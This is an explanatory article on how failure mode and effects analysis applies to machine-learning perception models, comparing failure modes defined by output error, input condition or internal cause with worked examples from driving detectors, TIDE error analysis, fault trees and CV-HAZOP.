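# Defining failure modes of machine-learning models by output error, input condition or internal cause

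## What a failure mode is, and three ways to apply the term to a neural network

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method in which engineers use a worksheet to list the ways an item can fail, along with the causes of each failure, its effects and the measures that control it. Each row describes one failure mode, meaning the manner in which the item fails to perform its function. Engineers developed the method mainly for hardware. The US Department of Defense's military standard *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) excludes software from its scope. Later guides repeat its definitions almost word for word.

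Engineers now want similar lists for neural networks, such as those that find pedestrians in camera images or tumours in scans. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by comparing the program's outputs with the correct answers on many examples. In the failure-mode column, engineers can list an output error, which is a difference between the model's output and the correct answer, such as a missed pedestrian. They can instead list an input condition, which is a describable property of the scene, such as night or occlusion (one object hiding part of another). Or they can list an internal cause, which is a property of the trained model, or of its data and training, that produces output errors.

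### One row of a worksheet

The function of a valve in a motor's cooling circuit, for example, is to open and let coolant through when a controller sends a signal. The failure mode is that the valve stays closed. The cause might be corrosion that has seized the stem. The immediate effect is that no coolant passes, and the final effect is that the motor overheats and shuts down. The engineer also records the existing controls, which detect the failure or reduce its effects. Here they are a flow sensor that raises an alarm and a bypass pipe that an operator can open by hand.

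Three ratings follow, which Bahr, Wehner and colleagues (2024) write in set notation in *Knowledge graph enhanced retrieval-augmented generation for failure mode and effects analysis*. A failure mode *f* has an effect E(*f*), a cause C(*f*) and a measure M(C(*f*)) against that cause. Severity S rates the effect, occurrence O rates the cause and detection D rates the measure. Each rating runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is the worst, so a D of 5 means that the controls will hardly ever catch the failure. The product S × O × D is the risk priority number. If the valve gets 4 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detection, its number is 24 out of a possible 125. A milder but more frequent failure rated 2, 4 and 3 also gets 24, so the product ranks rows only roughly.

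Guides differ in detail. The NASA Goddard Space Flight Center handbook *Guideline for Failure Modes and Effects Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Lindsey, 2024) attaches the occurrence rating to the failure mode itself and ties it to probabilities. A rating of 2 means a chance of failure above 2% and up to 15%, and a 5 means a chance above 50%.

To find the rows, the Department of Defense has analysts work from the item's stated requirements and compare each function with a short checklist of typical failures. According to the checklist, the valve could open too early, fail to open when it should, open intermittently, fail to close, lose its flow while open, or pass too little coolant. The last item on the checklist is "other unique failure conditions".

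### How the level of analysis decides the column

A Department of Defense standard defines a failure mode as the way a failure is observed, and a cause as the basic reason for it. A handbook for the standard, the Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), illustrates the difference with a transistor. The mode is an open circuit, measurable from outside, and the mechanism is the cracked piece of silicon inside that causes it.

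That boundary moves, however, when the engineer analyses a larger or smaller item. The European space standard, ECSS's *Failure modes, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA)* (2001), makes this a rule for joining worksheets. The end effect at one level becomes the failure mode at the next level up, and the failure mode at the lower level becomes its cause. The rule gives three rows for the valve.

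| Item | Cause | Failure mode | End effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stem | Corrosion | Stem seizes | Valve stays closed |
| Valve | Stem seizes | Valve stays closed | Circuit carries no coolant |
| Cooling circuit | Valve stays closed | Circuit carries no coolant | Motor overheats |

"Stem seizes" is a failure mode in a worksheet about stems but a cause in a worksheet about valves. In Lindsey's handbook, the label depends on the depth of the analysis. An analyst who treats a unit as a black box enters its internal failures as causes, while one who works at the level of single parts enters them as modes. Her ground rules also keep the level constant within one analysis, but a ballast-system example in the UK Ministry of Defence's *FMEA/FMECA* puts mode and cause in the same column.

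### Why a trained network supplies neither a parts list nor a full specification

Engineers can fill in a hardware worksheet part by part, or they can list the outputs the item should deliver and the ways each can go wrong. For the part-by-part method, the Reliability Analysis Center asks for schematics, a parts list and a thorough knowledge of the system. It also publishes statistics on the ways common parts fail. For one type of transistor, 57% of recorded failures were due to excessive leakage, 34% to a low breakdown voltage and 9% to an open circuit.

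A network's weights file and layer diagram cannot serve as a parts list, because no designer gave any single weight a function that the engineer could write in the second column. Weights also don't crack or corrode, so a network that misses a pedestrian is computing exactly what its training produced. Retraining changes the weights, so failure statistics from last year's version may not apply to this year's.

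An engineer can identify more failure modes by starting from the required outputs. Given the requirement "report every pedestrian and nothing else", an engineer can work out that a detector may miss a person, report one who is not there, or put the box around a person in the wrong place. But the engineer can't tell from the requirement which images will lead to these errors. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the data specify what a machine-learning component should do, and this specification will always be incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. It is also unclear, according to the report, how anyone would formally specify that an image contains a car. People can agree on the right answer for each image and still have no written rule that covers all of them.

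Describing the surroundings instead of the images has a similar limit. A system's operating domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, argue that engineers can describe this domain only coarsely. An intersection has signs, lanes and road users, each with its own colour and texture, and the light and weather vary too. As the description gets more detailed, the number of combinations becomes practically infinite.

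### The chain of causes in ISO 21448

The international road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 deals with vehicles that behave dangerously even though every part works as built, a case the valve example does not cover. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) describes the standard's cause-and-effect model in detail.

The chain begins with a functional insufficiency, which is a gap in the specification or a performance limit that can lead to hazardous behaviour even though nothing has broken. For example, a detection range may be specified too short for the roads on which the car will drive, or a detector may find too few obstacles. An insufficiency can lie dormant for a long time until a triggering condition activates it. A triggering condition is a combination of scene conditions, such as an obstacle of unusual appearance in bad weather. The detector then makes an output error by returning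 nothing where the obstacle stands. Abrecht and colleagues, following the standard, call this an output insufficiency. The error may lead to hazardous vehicle behaviour, such as a failure to brake.

The last step does not always follow. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that missing an obstacle in one frame may do no harm, because the car can brake harder a moment later, but missing it repeatedly throughout an approach can cause a collision. They therefore describe hazardous errors as patterns over time, such as the total time for which the detector loses an obstacle. Abrecht and colleagues describe an error that is harmless for a different reason. A network misclassifies a new kind of stop sign, unlike any in its training data, as another sign that also requires stopping, so the car still stops.

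Each of the three definitions of a failure mode refers to a different link in this chain. Input conditions are triggering conditions, or individual parts of them. Internal causes are functional insufficiencies of the trained network, or whatever in the data and training produced them. Abrecht and colleagues call that earlier source a "safety concern" and give the missing signs in the training data as their example. (A gap in the specification counts as an internal cause only if it shaped the data or the training.) Output errors come next in the chain. Under all three definitions, the engineer lists vehicle behaviour in the effect column.

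Models like this one derive from an older chain of fault, error and failure in dependable computing, which Algirdas Avizienis and colleagues set out in a widely used taxonomy. An active fault produces an error in the system's state, and the error becomes a failure when it reaches the system's service. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's vocabulary follows this pattern, with insufficiencies as faults, a component's wrong outputs as errors, and hazardous behaviour as the vehicle's failure. If the detector is considered alone, a missed obstacle is already a failure, because reporting obstacles is its whole service. The labels therefore change with the level of analysis, as the worksheet columns do.

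On a strict reading of the hardware definition, output errors fit best in the failure-mode column of a detector's worksheet, because they are what an observer sees. Internal causes would belong in the cause column, or in a worksheet one level down. Input conditions are harder to place, because a condition such as night is not a failure. The closest match in the Department of Defense's worksheet is the column for mission phase and operating mode, and Lindsey's ground rules exclude weather from the analysis. For a detector that works from camera images, that exclusion would leave out much of what engineers most want to know, which is probably one reason "night" ends up in the failure-mode column.

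### One missed pedestrian, three rows

Suppose a car is driving down a dark street when a person steps out from between two parked vehicles, their legs hidden by a bonnet. The car's pedestrian detector has learned to rely heavily on visible legs, because nearly all the pedestrians in its training images showed them. This is a shortcut, meaning a rule that works on the training data by using a feature that does not determine the correct answer. In daylight the head and torso would be enough for the detector to find the person, but in the dark they are not, so it misses the person.

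| Row defined by | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Existing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output error | Detector misses a pedestrian | Reliance on visible legs, among others | Car does not brake | Radar may register the person |
| Input condition | Pedestrian at night with legs hidden | Reliance on visible legs | Detector misses the person; car does not brake | Test drives at night past parked cars |
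| Internal cause | Detector relies on visible legs | Few training images with hidden legs | Misses at night when legs are hidden; car does not brake | Review of the training images |

All three rows describe the same event, but each groups it with different cases. The first also includes a child whom the detector misses at noon because of glare. The second includes a half-hidden person whom it misses at night only because the image is too noisy. It also includes many scenes that the detector handles correctly, because a condition rarely causes an error every time. The third includes a missed person in a floor-length coat at dusk, and perhaps a false alarm if two thin posts look enough like legs.

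The occurrence rating also changes meaning from row to row. In the first row, it reflects how often the detector misses a pedestrian under any conditions. In the second, an engineer has to multiply the frequency of the condition by the miss rate under it. If one encounter in 1,000 involves a half-hidden pedestrian at night, and the detector misses 30% of those people, the row accounts for three misses in 10,000 encounters. In the third, reliance on legs is present from the day training ends, unlike corrosion, which develops with wear. Its probability is therefore 1, and on a scale like Lindsey's it would get the top rating even if it hardly ever led to a miss. For internal causes, the useful figure is the frequency of the resulting errors.

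### Completeness, overlap and mitigations

A list is complete if every error belongs to at least one row, and rows overlap if an error belongs to more than one. Hardware analysts usually assume that their list is complete and its rows don't overlap. The Reliability Analysis Center has them assign each failure mode its share of the part's failures, and the shares add up to 100%, as the transistor's 57%, 34% and 9% do. That total has a clear meaning only if each failure goes into exactly one row.

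When failure modes are defined by input condition, their shares can add up to 100% without covering every failure, because the conditions can overlap. If a model misses 100 pedestrians, 40 of them at night and 35 behind an obstruction, with 15 counted in both groups, the two shares add up to 75%, but the rows cover only 60 of the misses. Adding a row for rain with 25 misses, all of them at night, brings the total to exactly 100%, but the same 40 misses still have no row. Engineers therefore have to check separately whether the rows overlap and whether they cover every failure.

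A list of failure modes may cover every error found in testing and still omit many that the model will make elsewhere in its operating domain. Adding a row called "other", like the last item on the Department of Defense's checklist, makes the list complete but doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

The remaining test concerns the mitigations that a row suggests, meaning measures that make an error rarer or keep it from causing harm. Abrecht and colleagues doubt that engineers can get far by addressing wrong outputs directly, because very different triggering conditions can lead to the same wrong output and need different remedies. They add that one remedy can serve several problems, as when a vehicle combines the readings of several sensors. In the invented case, the first row suggests adding a second sensor. The second suggests more training images of half-hidden people at night, or a lower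 speed past parked cars after dark. The third suggests training the detector to rely less on legs, which is the most specific proposal and also the easiest to get wrong. If the detector was missing people because their torsos were too dark, the new training may not make the misses any rarer.

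## Failure modes defined by output error

Engineers can list the failure modes defined by output error before anyone has trained the model, because these follow from the form of the output. A classifier that assigns each image to one of *k* classes can err only by returning the wrong class. Each of the *k* correct classes has *k* − 1 wrong alternatives, so there are *k*(*k* − 1) failure modes, or 90 for ten classes.

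A detector has to find objects as well as classify them. It can miss an object of any class, which adds *k* rows, and it can report an object of any class where there is none, which adds another *k*. The total is *k*(*k* − 1) + 2*k*, or *k*(*k* + 1), so a detector with ten classes has 110 rows. A detector with a single class, such as "pedestrian", has two rows, one for misses and one for false detections.

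These rows cover only the class that the detector returns, but its answer may also be late or intermittent. Campean, Yildirim and colleagues (2024), in *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems*, looked for further rows in a checklist from the FMEA handbook of the American and German car industries, which lists seven ways a function can fail: absent, partial, degraded, intermittent, unintended, excessive or delayed. They examined which of these apply when the output is a category, such as the type of a traffic sign, rather than a quantity, such as braking force. They dropped "degraded" and "excessive" because a category can't be slightly too high, only wrong, and they had already put wrong categories under "partial". They also added early outputs as an eighth type, so that different teams would not file the same event under different headings.

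### Grouping the rows by consequence

An engineer would struggle to rate 110 rows one by one, and many of them have the same effect on the car. Czarnecki, in *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, treats a misperception as irrelevant to safety if the perceived and real scenes have the same set of safe actions. In his example, the car should continue if the lane ahead is clear, stop if it contains a static obstruction, and follow if it contains another vehicle.

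Suppose four of a detector's ten classes are kinds of moving vehicle, four are static obstacles, and two are harmless things such as plastic bags and puddles. An empty stretch of lane requires the same action as a puddle. The 110 rows then reduce to five.

| Correct answer | Detector returns | Original rows | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle or static obstacle | Harmless object or nothing | 24 | Car drives towards an obstruction |
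| Harmless object or nothing | Vehicle or static obstacle | 24 | Car slows or stops without need |
| Static obstacle | Vehicle | 16 | Car tries to follow something that isn't moving |
| Vehicle | Static obstacle | 16 | Car stops when it could follow |
| Any | Another label from the same group | 30 | No change in the safe action |

The engineer can also set a different limit for each group. In Czarnecki's illustrative requirements, the tolerated uncertainty is 10⁻⁹ for whether something obstructs the lane, but 10⁻⁴ for whether the obstruction is a vehicle or a static object.

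A grouping like this holds only for one manoeuvre. If the detector mistakes a pedestrian in the lane for a bin, the car has to stop either way. If the pedestrian is at the kerb, the same mistake matters because a pedestrian, unlike a bin, might step into the road.

### Sorting a detector's boxes into six types

*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) sorts a detector's errors into six types and measures how much each type lowers the detector's overall score, which counting the possible errors doesn't show. The toolbox needs only the detector's output file and the correct answers, so it requires no knowledge of what happens inside the model.

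It measures position by intersection over union (IoU), the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, a predicted box of the same size that is 10 pixels too far to the right shares 3,000 pixels with it. Together the boxes cover 5,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.6. If the predicted box is 20 pixels too far to the right, the IoU falls to 0.33.

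Bolya and colleagues use two IoU thresholds. A box is in the right place if its IoU with an object is at least 0.5, and on the background if its IoU with every object is 0.1 or less. A box between these thresholds is near an object but badly placed.

Suppose an image shows three pedestrians, A, B and C, and a cyclist, D, all well apart, and the detector returns six boxes.

| Predicted box | Highest IoU | Error type | Correction |
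|---|---|---|---|
| "Pedestrian" | 0.60 with A | None | None |
| "Pedestrian", with lower confidence | 0.52 with A | Duplicate | Delete the box |
| "Pedestrian" | 0.33 with B | Localisation | Move the box onto B |
| "Pedestrian" | 0.75 with D | Classification | Change the class to "cyclist" |
| "Cyclist" | 0.33 with C | Classification and localisation | Delete the box |
| "Pedestrian" | 0.04 with A | Background | Delete the box |
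| No box | No match for C | Missed object | Take C out of the count of true objects |

C appears twice. The "cyclist" box near C has both the wrong class and the wrong position, and Bolya and colleagues delete such boxes because nobody can be sure which object they belong to. That leaves C without a box, so C also counts as missed. B and D do not, because the corrections to their boxes turn them into correct detections. (A box that lies across two objects needs a tie-breaking rule as well.)

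The correction for a missed object does not add a box, because the box would need an invented confidence score, which would itself affect the result.

### The gain from each correction, and a check on completeness

The score is average precision (AP). To calculate it for one class, the toolbox ranks all the boxes from most to least confident. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that those boxes have found. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, on a scale from 0 to 100. The overall score is the mean AP over all classes.

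The gain for an error type *t* is the rise in AP when the toolbox corrects that type alone:

ΔAP(*t*) = AP(with *t* corrected) − AP(original)

Suppose an image shows two pedestrians. The detector's most confident box is on a lamp post, its next box is on one of the pedestrians, and it misses the other. Half of the boxes are correct and half of the pedestrians are found, so the AP is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 out of 100. If the toolbox deletes the lamp-post box, precision rises to 1 and AP rises to 50. If it instead removes the missed pedestrian from the count, recall rises to 1 and AP also rises to 50. Each error type therefore has a gain of 25.

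With both corrections, AP is 100. Correcting every type of error always gives this result if the list of types is complete, because each false box either disappears or becomes a correct detection, and each missed object either gains a box or is no longer counted. If AP reached only 97, some errors would not belong to any type on the list. The engineer can therefore test whether the list is complete, which the hardware worksheets don't allow.

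The same example shows why the order of corrections matters. If the toolbox deletes the lamp-post box first, that correction appears to add 25 points, and correcting the missed pedestrian appears to add 50. Reversing the order swaps the two gains, so whichever error is corrected last looks twice as important. Bolya and colleagues found this effect in the standard analysis tool for COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, which corrects errors in sequence and leaves background errors until near the end. When they swapped the order of background and classification errors, the apparent contribution of background errors shrank drastically. They therefore measure the gain from each correction against the original score.

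The drawback is that the separate gains don't add up to the detector's full shortfall. In the example they total 50, although the detector was 75 points short of 100. Bolya and colleagues report the same for Mask R-CNN, a widely used detector that also outlines each object. Its AP was 58.1. Correcting all false detections gained 15.9 points and correcting all misses gained 17.8, which brings the total to only 91.8. A hardware worksheet requires shares of failures that total 100%, so an engineer can't enter these gains as those shares.

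The breakdown is still more informative than the score. Bolya and colleagues compared Mask R-CNN with a version that added a step to rescore its outlines, and found that AP rose by only 0.2 points. Localisation errors reduced the new version's AP by 1.5 points less than the original's, but classification errors, background errors and misses each reduced it by 0.3 to 0.7 points more.

How much an error in a box's position matters depends on the use. Bolya and colleagues argue that for a tumour detector, the right class probably matters more than the exact position of the box, which a person can correct by hand. A robot that has to grasp an object needs an accurate position.

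The completeness check also depends on the thresholds. With the usual IoU threshold of 0.5, Mask R-CNN's boxes had an AP of 61.7, and correcting localisation errors raised it by 6.2 points. With a threshold of 0.9, the AP was 12.0, and the same correction raised it by 55.1 points. The boxes were the same, and correcting all six error types would give an AP of 100 at either threshold. The check confirms that every error under a given definition has a type, but not that the definition suits the task.

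### Whether a learned component has only one failure mode

On one view, all of these rows belong to a single failure mode. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, studied how machine learning fits that standard, which covers malfunctions in road vehicles and calls for analyses such as FMEA. They separate faults from failure modes. Some faults, such as a flaw in the training set, learning algorithm or network layout, are specific to machine learning. They argue that these faults can only raise the component's error rate, so there is only one type of failure, an incorrect output for some input. Most failures of ordinary software take the same form. They conclude that the standard's existing recommendations on failure analysis apply to learned components without change.

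The argument is sound for the kinds of output error. A hand-written detector would have the same 110 rows as a trained one. A list with a single row is also complete and free of overlap.

A single row for all output errors is of little use for rating severity and frequency. Suppose a detector makes an error in 5% of frames and only one error in 10,000 is dangerous. The row would combine the severity of the worst error with the frequency of all errors, so an engineer could not tell from it whether a new version of the detector was safer.

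In 2019, Salay and Czarnecki, with Angus, proposed a more detailed analysis called classification FMEA, a version of the worksheet for components that classify what a car's sensors detect. Analysts assess the risk of a misclassification by tracing its effects from perception to the control of the car. The failure mode is still the output error, but its severity depends on what the car does next.

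Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, then moved from single errors to patterns of errors. They call an output error in a single frame a misperception, and a set of misperceptions that share some property a misperception pattern. A pattern might contain every frame in which the detector misses an object within 20 metres of the car. It can also describe a whole drive, for example one in which such misses occur in at least 30% of the frames.

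A hazardous pattern is a sequence of errors paired with a scenario in which the errors lead to a crash. In one example, a car is waiting to turn left at an intersection. If the detector misses an oncoming vehicle for several frames, or places it too far away, the car may turn into its path. The same errors may be harmless when the other vehicle is far off.

The pairing lets an engineer calculate a crash rate. Suppose a car makes such a turn once in 50 trips, the dangerous pattern occurs in one turn in 100,000, and half of those cases end in a crash. The car would then crash once in 10 million trips. The calculation is valid only if the pattern includes every sequence of errors that would be dangerous in that scenario, which Salay and colleagues treat as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. The single row was automatically complete, but here the engineer has to demonstrate completeness.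 The rows are also no longer defined by output error alone, because each one includes a description of the scene.

### Deriving error patterns from the behaviour of the car

Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe a method for finding harmful patterns of perception errors over time. The analyst starts with an intended behaviour, such as braking for a stationary vehicle, and applies guide words such as "no", "less" and "more" to identify deviations such as interrupted braking, weak braking and unnecessarily hard braking. The analyst then uses a model of the scenario to work out which interruptions of braking would end in a collision. Finally, the analyst traces those interruptions back through the software that plans the car's actions and predicts other vehicles' movements, to the perception errors that would cause them.

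The resulting pattern may depend only on the total time without a detection, whether the misses come in one stretch or several. The analyst can then set an upper bound on how often the pattern may occur.

Over 12 frames, each a hit or a miss, a detector can produce 4,096 different sequences. Grouping them by number of misses reduces these to 13 cases. But this grouping treats early and late misses alike, and a miss late in the approach leaves less time to brake.

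Recognising dangerous errors while the car is driving is harder than defining them. In the tests in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), two standard types of classifier improved safety no more than a random monitor did, and they raised so many false alarms that the driver would often have had to take over. A monitor that used fuzzy rules caught dangerous misperceptions without so many false alarms.

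### Misses and false alarms in a fault tree

When the output is yes or no, an engineer can place the two output errors directly in a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event down to the failures that can cause it. Pai (2025) does this in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* for an aircraft system that warns pilots when they are taxiing towards a "No Entry" sign.

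The top event in the tree is a malfunction of the alert, which is either an alert without a reason or a missing alert. Lower down, the sign detector malfunctions by confirming a sign that isn't there or failing to confirm one that is. These are the two rows for a detector with a single class, and they can't overlap, because a sign is either present or not. Pai separates a missing alert from a loss of the alert function, since an alert can be missing while all the equipment is working. An earlier analysis of the same system had treated a missing alert as a loss of that function.

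Pai then calculates how reliable the detector has to be. The detector examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches, and the system confirms a sign if at least six of them contain a detection. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations. If the detector misses the sign in 10% of images, the chance of seven or more misses out of 12 is about 0.5 in 10,000. Pai sets 10% as the highest acceptable miss rate per image. The system would only just meet its target at a miss rate of about 12.4% per image.

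Pai calculates that testing such a requirement takes at least 26,393 independent images for the estimated miss rate to have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being off by more than 1.2 percentage points.

The calculation treats misses in successive images as independent. Pai defends this assumption, but the result depends heavily on it. Suppose one sign in 1,000 is so faded that the detector misses it in every image. The system will then fail at least 10 times in 10,000 approaches, five times the limit, while the average miss rate per image rises only from 10% to about 10.1%. A persistent error of the kind Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe could therefore be hard to detect from the per-image miss rate.

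Pai's numbers also cover only misses. The calculation applies to scenes that contain a sign, and it assumes that nothing else in view could be mistaken for one. The tree includes false alarms but doesn't give them a separate limit.

### What depends on the class list and the output format

The 110 rows are complete only for the ten classes chosen for the detector. Adding an eleventh, such as "electric scooter", adds 22 rows and can turn previously correct answers into errors. If no class covers fallen trees, failing to detect one is not an error on the list, even if the car hits the tree.

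Engineers can at least choose the classes systematically. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023) derives them from legal, safety and perception requirements. The legal categories are the minimum needed to comply with regulations and apply to any object a car may encounter, including rare ones. This makes a gap like the fallen tree less likely, but any gap that remains still won't show up in the list of rows.

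A list of output errors also omits correct outputs that lead to harm. In *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) describe a lane-keeping system that accurately measures its distance from old lane markings that road workers have replaced. The car may then steer into the next lane. Whether this is an output error depends on how the engineer worded the system's function. The output is correct if the function is to locate painted lines, but if the function is to locate the lane currently in force, the output is wrong and the list already covers it.

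Free text is a more serious problem because it has no fixed set of answers to derive the rows from. In *Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models for Surgical Tool Detection*, Poudel, Simon and Linte (2026) tested three vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text. The models had to find surgical instruments in images from robot-assisted prostate operations. The researchers could sort the errors into TIDE's six types because they had restricted the replies. For the models without extra training, the prompt listed seven instruments and asked for the names and box coordinates in a fixed format.

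Sorting the errors by type showed that the models had very different weaknesses. InternVL3.5 missed 2,623 of the 2,861 instruments in the test images. LLaVA1.5 returned all seven instruments for every image, and 4,220 of its boxes had both the wrong class and the wrong position. Qwen2.5, the best of the three, missed 1,170 instruments and gave the wrong class in 1,313 boxes. After it was trained on images from the same kind of operation, it missed 329 instruments and gave the wrong class in 249 boxes.

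The models did not return a confidence score with each box, so Poudel and colleagues could not calculate average precision and counted errors instead. This also meant they could not check for completeness by confirming that correcting all the errors raised average precision to 100.

If a surgeon asked one of these models to describe the scene, the six types would not cover every possible error. The reply might name the right instrument but attribute it to the wrong robot arm, describe it as cutting when it is holding tissue, or leave out a bleeding vessel. Limiting the length of the reply makes the number of possible replies finite but still too large to list. A model that composes its text from a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments can produce about 10⁴⁷⁰ different replies of 100 fragments.

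Two broad rows, "states something false" and "leaves out something required", would cover nearly every error, but a wrong colour would share a row with an invented haemorrhage. The single row of Salay and colleagues has the same weakness. To write narrower rows, an engineer has to decide in advance which statements to check, such as those about whether each of the seven instruments is present. The rows then don't cover any other false statement in the reply.

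## Failure modes defined by input conditions listed in advance

Before a pedestrian detector has made any errors, engineers can list the input conditions that might make it fail. The list helps them decide which scenes to test, whereas knowing only that the detector can miss a pedestrian does not. They can take the conditions from a description of the operating domain, or follow the light from its source to the camera and ask what could go wrong at each point.

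### Conditions taken from the operating domain

A description of an operating domain lists factors such as weather, lighting and road type, and the values each can take. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) distinguishes three levels of detail in the scenarios testers derive from such a description. A functional scenario is described in words, such as "a pedestrian crosses a wet road at night". A logical scenario gives each factor a range and a distribution, for example a walking speed between 0.5 and 2 metres per second. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every factor, so a tester can run it in a simulator.

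ISO 21448 classifies scenarios as known or unknown to the developers, and as safe or unsafe. A list written from the operating domain can contain only known scenarios. It can also name factors but miss a dangerous arrangement of them. Hodge and colleagues point out that an obstacle in one place may be hazardous only if other obstacles are in particular places.

### Guide words for light, objects and cameras

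Chemical engineers developed hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) to study flows through pipework. Analysts combine each parameter of a system, such as pressure, with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than", and ask what each deviation would mean. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) applied the method to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP*.

They treat vision as a flow of information that can be lost at seven locations: the light source, the medium that the light crosses, a single object, several objects together, the camera's optics, its electronics and the algorithm. Each location has its own parameters, such as the transparency of the medium and the particles in it. Pairing the 52 parameters with 17 guide words gives 884 combinations. At least three of the researchers worked through each location, and the analysis took a year. Some combinations had no sensible meaning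 and others had several, so the final list had 947 entries. Four of them, slightly simplified, show the pattern.

| Location and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | More | The light is stronger than expected | Lit objects are overexposed |
| Single object, texture | No | The surface looks uniform | No reliable matches between two views |
| Several objects, positions | Spatial periodic | Similar objects form a regular pattern | The algorithm confuses one with another |
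| Camera electronics, exposure | Less | The exposure is shorter than expected | Underexposure hides details |

The second entry matters most for stereo vision, which estimates distance by matching points between two cameras' images. A blank white wall has no distinct points to match.

Because the list is meant for any vision task, users first have to filter it. Six experts did this for stereo vision. They kept 289 entries, rejected 552 as not applicable, and found another 106 impossible to judge from existing images. They then searched three widely used test datasets for the 289 hazards and found 34, 57 and 76 of them, so even the most complete dataset contained only about a quarter.

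Zendel and colleagues also tested whether the hazards made errors more likely. They outlined the affected areas in the images and ran six stereo algorithms. On the two datasets with nearly complete reference measurements, the error rate in the outlined areas was 1.15 to 1.97 times the rate for the whole image, so the experts had evidently picked out difficult areas. But these were conventional algorithms, not trained networks, and a network's weak points also depend on its training images. An engineer can therefore use the list to choose what to test, but not to predict which entries will cause errors in a particular network.

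### From hazards to test images in WildDash

In *WildDash*, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2018) turned the checklist into a test set for semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns every pixel to a class such as road, person or sky. They merged the relevant entries into ten hazards, partly because they could not find enough images for each entry and partly because the cause of an effect is often not visible in the image. Blur, for example, can come from motion or poor focus.

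They took frames from dashboard-camera videos recorded around the world and rated each hazard in each frame as absent, low or high. The hidden test set had 141 of these frames. The scores below are for a model trained on 18,000 street images. Each score is the mean intersection over union across classes, calculated on pixels instead of boxes, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Hazard | Absent | Low | High | Impact |
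|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 32.2 | 23.5 | 17.0 | 0.47 |
| Underexposure | 31.5 | 31.0 | 20.8 | 0.34 |
| Car's own bonnet in view | 32.9 | 27.8 | 22.4 | 0.32 |
| Unusual road surface or covering | 29.0 | 32.2 | 26.6 | 0.17 |
| Lens distortion | 31.4 | 28.2 | 26.8 | 0.15 |
| Dirt, drops or reflections on windscreen | 31.8 | 28.5 | 27.8 | 0.12 |
| Unusual examples of a class | 29.0 | 30.7 | 27.9 | 0.09 |
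| Blur | 31.0 | 28.6 | 32.8 | 0.08 |
| Occlusion | 26.4 | 32.1 | 30.4 | 0.05 |
| Fog, rain or snow in the air | 30.2 | 29.3 | 29.3 | 0.03 |

The impact values follow from the formula

impact = 1 − min(low, high) / max(absent, low)

For overexposure this gives 1 − 17.0/32.2, or 0.47, so strong overexposure cut the model's score by almost half. The formula can never give a negative result, so it hides the fact that the model did better on badly blurred frames than on sharp ones, and better with heavy occlusion than with none. There are only 141 frames, and many contain several hazards at once, so the small differences in the lower half of the table may have little to do with the hazard named in each row.

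As the blur result illustrates, an input condition is not itself a failure. Suppose a detector makes errors on 3% of night images and 1% of daytime images, and a fifth of all images are taken at night. The detector then handles 97% of the images in a row called "night" correctly, and 57% of its errors happen by day. The row describes a failure mode only when the engineer adds what goes wrong, as in "misses pedestrians at night".

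### Guide words applied to what the system reports

*Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) uses similar guide words but applies them to the output of perception. "No" means that the system fails to identify something relevant in the scene, whereas in CV-HAZOP "no" combined with texture means a blank surface. "Other than" means that the system assigns the wrong class, and the paper adds "intermittent" for an object that the system finds, loses and finds again.

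The analyst first describes a scenario, including the type of road and any limits on the weather, and then fills in a table. For a camera used to keep a car in its lane, one parameter is the recognition of lane markings. Combining this parameter with "less" gives the deviation "fewer markings recognised than actually exist". The hazard is that the car follows a path that doesn't match its lane, and on a two-way road it may cross into oncoming traffic. Possible causes include a faulty camera, misinterpretation of its data and environmental factors that obscure the markings.

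The rows in this method are output errors, and input conditions appear only among the causes. A cause such as "environmental factors" could mean snow, worn paint or low sun, and a tester would need to know which. An analyst could use the York table to find which errors matter on which roads, and CV-HAZOP entries to make the causes more specific. Molloy and McDermid warn that the number of combinations can grow very quickly. They advise analysts to model the system at a suitable level and to note when a guide word only repeats an earlier result.

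### Camera faults as input conditions

Some input conditions originate in the camera. In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) applied failure mode and effects analysis to a vehicle camera's lens, body, colour filter, image sensor and image processor. Most of the failures alter the image, and the altered image is an input condition for the detector.

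The analysis could not show which faults mattered most, because there were no data for credible risk ratings. Ceccarelli and Secci therefore simulated 130 versions of the faults on street photographs and ran six car detectors on them. Dirt on the lens lowered average precision by a mean of less than three points, and dead pixels by about four points at most. Uncorrected colour fringes lowered it far more, and their strongest version, combined with blur, reduced one detector's average precision from 87 to less than 1.

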